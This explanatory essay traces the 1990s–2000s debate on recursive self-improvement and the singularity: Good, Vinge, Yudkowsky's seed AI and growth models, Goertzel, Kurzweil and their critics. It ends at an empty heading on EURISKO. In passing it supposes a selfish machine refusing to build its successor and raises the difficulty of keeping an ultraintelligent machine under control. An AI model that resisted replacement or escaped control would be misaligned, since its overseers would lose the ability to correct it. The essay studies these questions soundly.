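# Machines that design better machines: the early singularity debate and the risk of stagnation

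## What did early writers mean by machines that design better machines?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the thing that does the improving, so that each round can help the next. The standard example is a machine that designs a machine better at design than itself. The new machine can then do the same, and people no longer need to take part. Scientists were describing versions of this idea by the mid-twentieth century. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, a group of philosophers, economists, programmers and science-fiction writers argued about it at length, mostly online, under the name "technological singularity", meaning the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Some expected runaway improvement, while others expected the process to stall or settle on a poor result.

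The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in 1949. In lectures on automata (self-operating machines), he argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, follows this passage with one from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Von Neumann wrote about construction and complexity, and Turing about machines that learn, but the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, focused on design.

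### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1959) first made the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM. He wrote that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will then "clearly occur". The machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, in his view, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

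Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how engineers might get there. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Its makers would then educate the baby Newton, teaching it how it was built among other things, and have it design a successor that was larger and far cheaper for its size. Good expected "explosive" progress in science to follow, by which he meant far faster than any science had moved before. His guess for the date was 1978.

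The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. The argument fits in a paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
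3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends heavily on Good's definition. Few people would deny that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual activities also beats everyone at designing machines. Such a machine could plausibly improve on its own design, since people managed to build it and a better designer should manage something better. But Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, while its builders would presumably be a large community drawing on decades of work. The machine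 could outdo each of them separately but not all of them together. To improve on its own design, it would also need a better design to exist and be able to find it.

An explosion requires more than one improvement. The new machine must improve on itself, as must its successor, and the gains must not shrink or slow down so quickly that the series stops. Good offered no argument for this in any of the three texts, writing "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in both later versions. He likewise asserted that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he stated the condition about docility without showing how to meet it.

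Good recognised these gaps. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work, but he called it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In a footnote he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, much as a business can grow too large, although he preferred other explanations for the limits of human genius. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

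### Minsky's two conditions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, considered the same idea from a programmer's perspective in a September 1966 article for Scientific American. The magazine's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage from it. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programmers could write programs that substantially improved themselves, he predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Yampolskiy (2015) reproduces a longer extract in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity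 via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In it, Minsky expected the machine to improve its model of itself along with everything else, and declined to say how near the threshold was.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human being, whereas Minsky's starts with a program that understands its own workings well enough to use its problem-solving power on them. A program could conceivably do that while remaining much duller than a person in most respects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main participants in the later debate, called a program built for this purpose a "seed AI". Minsky's second condition, that the program can recognize an improvement, matters because a program that misjudges what counts as one can rewrite itself repeatedly without getting any better.

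### Vinge's routes and his shorter time-scale

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, gave the idea the name under which it spread. In an essay that he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
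- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- interfaces so intimate that the person and the computer together count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Every route except the biological one depends on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady trend in hardware. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

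Only the first route looks much like Good's machine. Vinge thought it very likely that "intelligence amplification", his name for joining people with computers and networks, was an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. But all his routes share the next step in Good's argument. Once something smarter than people drives progress, it can work on creating something smarter still, and Vinge expected that to happen "on a still-shorter time scale".

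Vinge argued by analogy. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new design in the world itself, by whether the animal lives or dies. People can simulate the world in their heads, asking what would happen if they did this or that, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that could run such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

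This is a reasonable argument for one large jump in speed. It does less to show that further jumps would follow at ever shorter intervals. Vinge said only that he saw "no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities. His distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind adds to this difficulty. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand subjective years might never reach a single human insight. The analogy with simulation is mostly about speed, so it supports the weak kind better than the strong. Vinge also described the opposite outcome, in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate its design.

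### Three claims under one word

By 1998 the word "singularity" was causing trouble. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out that different authors meant different things by it, and that sometimes one author did so on different occasions. He separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** at some point technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates minds that greatly surpass human ones.
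- **Unpredictability:** beyond a certain point, nobody today can know what will happen.

One of these can be true while another is false. Superintelligent machines might arrive and speed up research only modestly, or progress might become extremely fast but stay predictable in broad outline. Bostrom doubted unpredictability in particular and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition of the singularity. He reasoned that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have grounds for trying to steer towards a good one. He thought the makers of a superintelligence would probably pass on their values to it, and that someone who knew those values could predict a fair amount about what came next.

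Vinge's reply made superintelligence central. In *Singularity*, a post to the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes him as calling verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". Vinge based this expectation mostly on analogy with the past. Hanson wrote that most people would grant that such radical changes could happen over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting a few years. Vinge had acknowledged that the transition might be slower, but Hanson still wanted an analysis supporting the fast one.

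Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which some regularity breaks down and nothing has to become infinite. The word has remained ambiguous. LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of these debates, divides believers in a singularity into schools of accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion, which is close to Bostrom's division but not identical. Good's 1965 argument falls under superintelligence and speed. It does not depend on unpredictability, although in the introduction to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* Good did ask who he was to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

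### Where the argument took place

Most of the debate happened by email. The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, brought together people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. According to lukeprog, its members worked through many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public writings. In 1998 Hanson edited an online symposium in which writers commented on Vinge's essay and Vinge replied, and the argument spread to the Extropians list that September. Yudkowsky later ran his own list, SL4, for people who already took such prospects seriously. KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, collected essays on the subject, and Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, published critics as well as enthusiasts.

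Good and Minsky had written years earlier and were not regulars in these exchanges. Among the regulars, Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI theorist who expected an explosion and wanted to bring one about safely. Hanson thought about growth rates as an economist would, and kept asking why this change should be so much faster than earlier ones. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that superhuman AI would follow quickly. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, asked how much smarter a change makes a program for each bit of complexity it adds. Anders Sandberg, trained in computational neuroscience, sorted the competing definitions, and Sandberg (2009) later reviewed the mathematical models behind them. Kurzweil argued from long-run curves of technological progress. People often write mailing-list posts after only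 an hour's thought, and many of these arguments were never fully worked out.

### Stall, local optimum and lock-in

The doubters had several different failures in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

A **stall** happens when the loop keeps running but yields ever smaller improvements, or none. Someone learning to touch-type gains a lot of speed in the first month, a little in the sixth, and almost nothing in the third year, however much they practise. Yampolskiy's example is a compiler that makes other programs run faster and can also process its own source code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the next by 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that escape diminishing returns, but this settles by definition what people on the mailing lists were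 arguing about.

A **local optimum** is a design that no small change improves, although a very different design would be better. A commuter who drives to work can adjust the route and departure time until no further change saves time, and never discover that the train takes half as long. Programs that search by small steps run the same risk, just as a climber who only steps upward can end up on a foothill. Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, discussed this method under its usual name, hill-climbing.

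**Lock-in** means that an early design or goal persists because later work builds on it or takes it as the standard, even though a better one exists. A country that chose a poor electrical socket a century ago keeps it because its buildings and appliances now fit it. In a self-improving program, the locked-in part could be the test it uses to decide whether a change is an improvement. If that test is slightly wrong, every later version will have been selected using a flawed test.

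A local optimum is one possible cause of a stall. Lock-in can cause harm even while a program is improving at full speed, because it may be getting better at the wrong thing.

The participants disagreed about three questions. The first was whether the loop would continue, with each improvement making the next one easier, or whether design problems would get harder faster than the designers got smarter. Good and Vinge expected it to continue, while Hanson and More asked why it would. The second was whether the loop would reach good designs even if it did continue, since a process that only builds on its last success is not guaranteed to find the best one. The third was what goals the machine would have. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might decline to build its successor, and his 1959 report had already said that the choice between utopia and extermination depended on the aim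 people gave the machine.

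## Why did they expect each improvement to speed up the next?

Good and Vinge expected each improvement to bring the next one sooner, but they did not work out how much sooner. Yudkowsky tried to in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it to the Extropians list in November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and summed up its practical advice as getting to the singularity "as fast as possible".

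### Two years, one year, six months

The essay starts from the observation that computing speed had been doubling about every two years. A blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes the opening steps. With the reasons filled in, they run as follows:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. The doubling comes from research, so speed doubles every two years of work.
3. A researcher that runs on a computer works faster when the computer does. What counts is therefore two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the researcher experiences them.

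Suppose that AIs reach human equivalence and take over the research. After two years they have done two years' work, and computing speed doubles. They now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals add up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Each interval takes up half of the time left before the end of the fourth year, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start, and about a day and a half remains. Mathematically, speed becomes infinite at the four-year mark. Yudkowsky used estimates of computing speeds at the time and of the human brain's processing power to calculate a date of 2021.

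Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list in *Whose fault are the infinities?* whether he had been the first to suggest that the function might actually go to infinity. He credited Good and Vinge with the idea of the underlying feedback and claimed only the idea of shrinking intervals as his own.

The sum holds only if every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the machines' doubled speed only offsets the extra work, and speed doubles every two calendar years, as it did with human researchers. If the work triples each time, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. The sum also depends on research being the only thing that takes time. A chip factory that takes eighteen months to build would stop the doubling times from continuing to halve, however fast its designers think.

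List members raised both problems. Clements (1999), in *Re: Whose fault are the infinities?*, pointed out that the doubling applies to the instructions per second that a given sum buys, not to the speed of any particular computer. He expected the time needed to move atoms into position, which the speed of light limits, to eventually dominate the cost of computing. A month earlier, in a thread about the roboticist Hans Moravec, Finney had doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because diminishing returns would set in. Brown (1999), in *RE: Hans Moravec*, answered that diminishing returns would not set in any time soon. He argued that making faster computers is unlike making faster aeroplanes and more like making more efficient factories, where engineers can get around a physical constraint by trying another approach.

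Clements's point rules out a literal infinity but only slightly weakens the forecast. Twenty doublings would make the machines about a million times faster, and in Yudkowsky's sequence all twenty fit within the four years. Finney's doubt is more serious, because diminishing returns could begin at the second doubling.

Yudkowsky later distinguished the argument from a weaker one that people confuse with it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined giving Intel's engineers much better or much worse computers. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to seventeen with better computers or nineteen with worse ones, because the engineers' computers were not what limited their progress. Faster machines make each interval shorter than the last only if they replace the researchers, so that the thinking speeds up too.

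### One equation for the different outcomes

A single equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = c I^p

Here I is the machine's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent p describes how strongly that rate depends on the machine's current ability. Economists use similar equations for human research.

The table shows what different values of p imply. In every row, ability starts at 1 and the first doubling takes two years. Ability here means research speed, so a machine at level 8 does eight years' work in one calendar year.

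| p | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 2,046 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years | 150 years | never |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.7 years | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
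| 2 | the same | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 4 years | 4 years |

When p is below 1, the machine improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Yudkowsky's 1996 sequence is the case p = 2, with c equal to one quarter. The case p = 1 corresponds to the work doubling each time speed doubles, so the work can grow almost that quickly and ability will still become infinite in finite time.

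Yudkowsky (1998) reached the same law in a different way in *AI big wins*, part of an exchange with Hanson. He wrote that if intelligence is constant, technology t grows exponentially, following t' = t, where t' is the rate of change of t. If intelligence grows with technology and determines how fast technology grows, he thought t' = e^t was "a more realistic model". Under that equation, technology reaches infinity in finite time. This is the same claim as the 1996 sequence in different units, although the growth looks much faster. If u stands for e^t, the equation becomes u' = u², which is p = 2 again. He gave no data for preferring this model.

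Nobody had data, partly because nobody had a unit for I. The choice of unit affects p, as chess illustrates. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time. Over more than thirty years, the ratings rose in a nearly straight line, while the programs' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. Measuring this progress in calculations per second would give p = 1, but using Elo points would give p = 0.

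### What a seed AI would rewrite

The 1996 argument was about hardware. By 1998 Yudkowsky was thinking mainly about software, and had written a long design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described as a "200K-tome". A successor, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, followed in 2001. Hanson read the first document and still found the argument muddled, so he translated it into equations, and Yudkowsky accepted the translation with a small reservation about terms. A seed AI can work on three things:

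- **Power** (P), the raw speed of its hardware. Improving it means designing better chips.
- **Optimisation** (O), the speed and compactness of its code. Improving it means making existing abilities run better.
- **Intelligence** (I), which Yudkowsky described as the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies. Improving it means designing new abilities.

How fast the AI can improve its intelligence, its code or its hardware depends on the current level of all three. More intelligence makes it better at optimising code, and more efficient code frees capacity on the same computer for new abilities. Yudkowsky imagined the AI alternating between adding intelligence and optimising, switching each time it got stuck. He assumed that it could not contribute to chip design until very late, so hardware would stay constant or improve at the human pace, whereas in the 1996 essay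 better hardware had come first.

With this design, the AI would not need to start at human level. It would have to match people only at improving its own code, which it could access directly, and not at conversation, science or business. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass human level over many rounds of rewriting. A seed AI could therefore start far below Good's ultraintelligent machine, but someone has to show that a program with so little intelligence can make useful changes to itself at all.

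Yudkowsky expected people to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before the program could carry on alone. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80 per cent of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving, and 10 per cent into making it friendly, which concerns its goals.

*Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 post to the SL4 list, sets out the order of work. GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. At the first milestone, the parts work in isolation. At the second, they work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, meaning that the programmers have planned every step in advance, although the machinery behind it is general. Later, the program modifies its own code, at first without understanding. Later still, it understands its own design and writes its own machine code.

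In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) explains why he put so much of the effort into the first part. The paper treats general intelligence as a system of many interdependent, specialised processes, which it describes at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This fits a little awkwardly with the equations, in which intelligence is a single quantity that the AI can raise. If the processes are interdependent, improving one may require changes to several others before the whole system improves.

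### Jumps and bottlenecks

In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" rather than the smooth curve that his 1996 sequence suggests. He expected slow progress only where people intervened or added computing power. If a gain in intelligence produces enough new efficiency to achieve the next gain, he reasoned, the process feeds itself and intelligence rises sharply. Otherwise, the process stops until people help.

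Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence, and each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains shrink quickly and add up to 2 units. If r is 0.9, they add up to 10, and if r is 0.99, they add up to 100. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. When r is close to 1, a slightly better design is therefore the difference between a program that soon stops improving much and one that improves a hundredfold. This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by a breakthrough.

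He assumed that the sum would be finite if the hardware stayed the same. He told Hanson that optimisation and redesign "have to bottleneck eventually", and that what mattered was whether the AI would by then be intelligent enough to invent much better hardware. He guessed that it would, if it started with human-level optimisation, some skill at designing software architecture, and a computer running about 10^13 operations a second. It would then develop nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, and build itself better machines. His seed AI therefore had to improve through changes to its code only until it could get better hardware.

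Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that for any reasonable function, the equation y' = f(y) gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. The table above contains counterexamples. With p at 0.5, ability keeps growing for centuries at a moderate pace, and with p at 1, the curve may be steep or shallow depending on c. In the series, r could just as well be 0.8, which yields a fivefold gain, neither flat nor explosive. Feedback can produce sharp jumps, but Yudkowsky needed a further reason to think they were the likely result.

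Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI differs in structure from anything that has existed before. Hanson had pointed out that people had long been making themselves smarter, by a broad definition, and that the result was steady growth. He added that people try the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. Yudkowsky replied that in human evolution "A" is optimised by "B", because natural selection improved the human brain while staying much the same itself. If people took control of their own genes, A would improve B and B would improve A, with a long delay each way. A seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C". Because it improves the same system that makes the improvements, he thought its course would be quite unlike the slower cases.

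The distinction is real, but it makes evidence hard to find. If nothing in nature improves itself in this way, past growth rates can't be used to predict how fast a seed AI would improve. Yudkowsky accepted this and said it was no time for reasoning by analogy. When Hanson asked what his estimates were based on, he answered that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. Yet he also used analogies, calling the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, a very sharp event and describing the history of AI as a few big wins among a great many failures. These examples support his view that progress comes in jumps, but they don't show that a program could make many jumps in a row without help. He admitted that he was guessing where the first bottleneck would come.

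### How deep must the rewriting go?

Ben Goertzel was one of the few people in the debate who was trying to build such a program. His company Webmind had failed, and in February 2002 he was working on its successor, Novamente. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, told the SL4 list that it would, when complete, be a seed AI capable of starting a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence. In another thread that week he distinguished three depths at which a mind might change itself. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, quotes them:

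1. The basic learning mechanisms stay fixed, but the mind acquires new ways of learning and of representing knowledge, as people do.
2. The mind can alter some of its basic machinery, like a brain that could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct.
3. The mind can replace the machinery altogether, like a brain that could rebuild itself from the molecules up.

Yudkowsky thought the important distinction was between the first depth and the other two. He called the first "weak" self-improvement, in which something outside the growing part does the improving and does not get better itself. In human culture, for example, people have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, and that knowledge makes it easier to learn more, but it has not changed the brain that does the learning. Growth of this kind has been roughly exponential. In "strong" self-improvement the improver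 changes too, so Yudkowsky concluded that one cannot safely assume the growth would also be exponential. A seed AI might improve more slowly than that early on and faster later.

This is more careful than his 1998 claims. Anyone who takes it seriously cannot use the steady growth of human knowledge to argue that a seed AI would also grow steadily, or that a young seed AI would keep up even a modest pace.

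Goertzel (2002) agreed in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* that depth eventually matters. He argued that any finite physical system has a ceiling on its intelligence if it keeps the same basic components, so it must eventually change them to get past that ceiling. He pictured a program as a stack of levels, with hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, the programming language, the AI program, and at the top the easily changed parts of that program. Intelligent changes at lower levels would tend to have larger effects. But he was unsure whether changes at different levels differ in kind. A person who gets a brain chip for fast arithmetic can suddenly do things that were impossible before, and so can a person who learns a new skill, to a lesser degree.

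Goertzel described a self-modifying AI as having a current program, which controls its behaviour, and a metaprogram, which looks for a better program to replace it. With unlimited computing power, the metaprogram could try every program up to a certain size, and building an AI would take a few hundred lines of code. With real computers, it needs a much cleverer search method. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, took days on moderately complex problems, and Goertzel thought millennia might be an optimistic estimate for a real system with complex goals.

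Goertzel planned for Novamente to start by rewriting what he called schema, small programs in a high-level language that controlled its thinking, and to leave its C++ source code alone. A schema would run about a hundred times slower than the equivalent C++ program, though a planned second version would narrow this to about ten times. Goertzel accepted the slower speed because schema were simpler, which kept the job manageable.

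Other list members disagreed about the slowdown. Eugene Leitl objected that a program lifting itself by its own efforts needs more computing power, and that losing touch with the machine level at the design stage sounded very wrong. Atkins (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, agreed with Goertzel. He argued that people, and perhaps parts of a self-modifying AI, need clean, high-level tools to think with, and that software can translate the result into fast machine code later. In the growth equation, a tenfold slowdown divides c by ten and leaves p unchanged. It would turn Yudkowsky's four years into forty, but it would not determine whether the loop runs away.

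Szegedy (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, doubted that anyone could distinguish the three depths mathematically. Almost any reasonably complex computing system can in principle perform the same computations as another, so the depths can differ only in efficiency. Proving such a difference would require choosing a class of tasks, defining a measure of efficiency, and showing that one depth does worse. Proofs that a task cannot run faster on a given system are extremely hard to find, and Szegedy thought he would have heard if somebody had found one. Goertzel had said that a formal treatment was possible and he might attempt it the following month. In the March paper, he wrote that he had no proofs from his formal definitions and called his main statement about self-modification a conjecture.

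### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil also expected improvement to speed up, but for a different reason. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two feedback loops. In the first, people use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next. In the second, a technology that becomes more effective attracts more money and effort, which speeds up its development. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new one replaces it.

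He supported this with data on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The integrated circuit was the fifth technology in this trend, after four that ranged from electromechanical calculators to separate transistors. He therefore expected the trend to continue after the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubled every ten years.

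In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil (2001) expected the singularity to come from "thousands of little steps", each the next generation of some company's products, rather than from one laboratory building a human-level intelligence. Engineers at Intel and elsewhere use this year's computers to design next year's, so no machine has to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI might fail because one design fails, whereas Kurzweil's trend would have to fail across a whole economy. But Kurzweil's data cover only what people achieved with better tools, and don't show what happens when machines can make improvements without people, which is the case Yudkowsky cared about.

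Yudkowsky and Kurzweil also had different aims. Yudkowsky had written a plan for bringing about the singularity. In June 2002, he complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil seemed interested only in predicting it and didn't understand any talk of influencing it.

Kurzweil did not believe that growth would become infinite. His 2001 essay describes the singularity as a nearly vertical phase of exponential growth in which rates stay finite. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) repeats that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange on KurzweilAI.net, discusses the model behind the law. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a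 rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give p = 1, an ordinary exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises and the result is a double exponential, which is faster but still finite.

Moravec had objected to the first assumption in 1999. He wrote to Kurzweil that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the computation and a chip layout that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain. Computing power should then grow exponentially with knowledge, and putting that into the model gives the equation Yudkowsky had used in 1998, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Moravec conceded that inventions often overlap or make one another obsolete, and the two agreed that Moravec's version was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic.

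The model still becomes infinite under an intermediate assumption, such as power growing with the square of knowledge. Any exponent above 1 is enough. Kurzweil admitted that a "rather subtle difference" in assumptions separated a finite surge from an infinite one. He simply supposed that growth would stop short of the infinite case, which he found hard to imagine.

### More's doubts, and McCarthy's

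Max More predicted slower change in that exchange, a position he said he was not used to taking. He expected a surge around the middle of the century. He mainly objected that Kurzweil's curves describe inventions, and that the effects of inventions depend on much else. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity rose noticeably in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. More saw the same problem at businesses he advised, where customer-management software projects often failed even though the software worked, because nobody had changed the procedures and incentives around it.

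He also worried that programming languages and tools had improved only slowly. Different parts of technology advance at different rates, and he expected the slower ones to hold back the faster ones.

Kurzweil answered each point. He said that new technologies spread faster than they used to, and that organisations that cannot change will lose out to others that can. His example for software was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that needed three hours of training, and by 2002 a far more accurate one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He denied that slow sectors hold back fast ones, arguing that people who still plough with oxen have not delayed Intel.

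The comparison with oxen is a weak reply, because chip designers do not depend on ox ploughs, but anyone building an intelligent machine depends on software. If software productivity doubles every six years while hardware doubles every year, software will increasingly limit the pace of progress, and Kurzweil's own estimate supports More on this. Kurzweil expected scientists to get around the problem by copying the software of human intelligence from the brain, and thought it conservative to say that they would have finished by 2029. More's points about organisations carry less weight against a seed AI, which has no staff to retrain. More thought that human habits would slow the approach to the singularity but might then stop mattering, so that the last stretch could go faster than Kurzweil's curves implied. He guessed that all these obstacles together might cause a delay of anywhere from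 a couple of years to twenty.

In March 2002, Edge published two short replies to Kurzweil's talk in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). Forrest Sawyer, a journalist, objected to Kurzweil's references to destiny and saw no evidence that evolution favours intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, agreed that human-level AI would come and would transform society, but he refused to predict when. He thought it needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500, although he doubted it would be as many as 500.

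Kurzweil's talk had already addressed the objection that nobody knew how to write the software. He argued that the brain's design cannot be impossibly complicated, because a compressed human genome fills only about 23 million bytes, and he said that researchers had working models of several dozen brain regions. If they succeeded in modelling the brain, engineers could build a human-level machine without the new ideas that McCarthy thought necessary. But engineers who had copied the brain might not know how to improve the copy, and improving it might require those ideas.

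McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. In his view, inventions changed human life more in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. At the start of the nineteenth century, crossing North America took an expedition, but by 1869 a railway crossed it. The battle of New Orleans was fought in 1815, weeks after the war had ended, because the news had not arrived; by 1870 there was a transatlantic cable. Anaesthetics, the germ theory of disease, electric light and the motor car also date from the nineteenth century. The twentieth century had produced antibiotics, television, nuclear energy and the computer, but McCarthy thought that most people would find a month without these easier to bear than a month without the nineteenth-century inventions. Kurzweil's essay, by contrast, asserts that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of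 the nineteenth.

Kurzweil's best data measure calculations per dollar, while McCarthy was judging how much an invention changes daily life. Both can be right if exponential growth in computing power improves life at only a steady or slowing rate. McCarthy wrote that there was no law of diminishing returns here and that "this is just how it worked out".

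## What happened when people built programs to improve themselves?

Programmers had been trying to write self-improving programs since the 1970s, although the machines McCarthy and Kurzweil disagreed about did not yet exist. The best-known attempt is EURISKO. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 and was running it at Stanford University in the early 1980s. He built it to overcome the limits of an earlier program, AM.

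AM looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. Lenat started it with about 100 simple concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how two of them worked. One was to define a new concept from the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. Some of the factorisations AM had collected were pairs, so it defined the set of pairs and looked at the numbers whose factorisations were in that set, which led it to the primes. The other heuristic was to try an operation on an interesting subset of its usual inputs. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the results were the even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

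AM created concepts by editing their definitions, which were short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Useful mathematical ideas happen to have short Lisp definitions, so a small edit to one often produced another useful idea. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits produced fewer and fewer useful ideas. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown write that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to find the new heuristics it needed for the fields it had reached.

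### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

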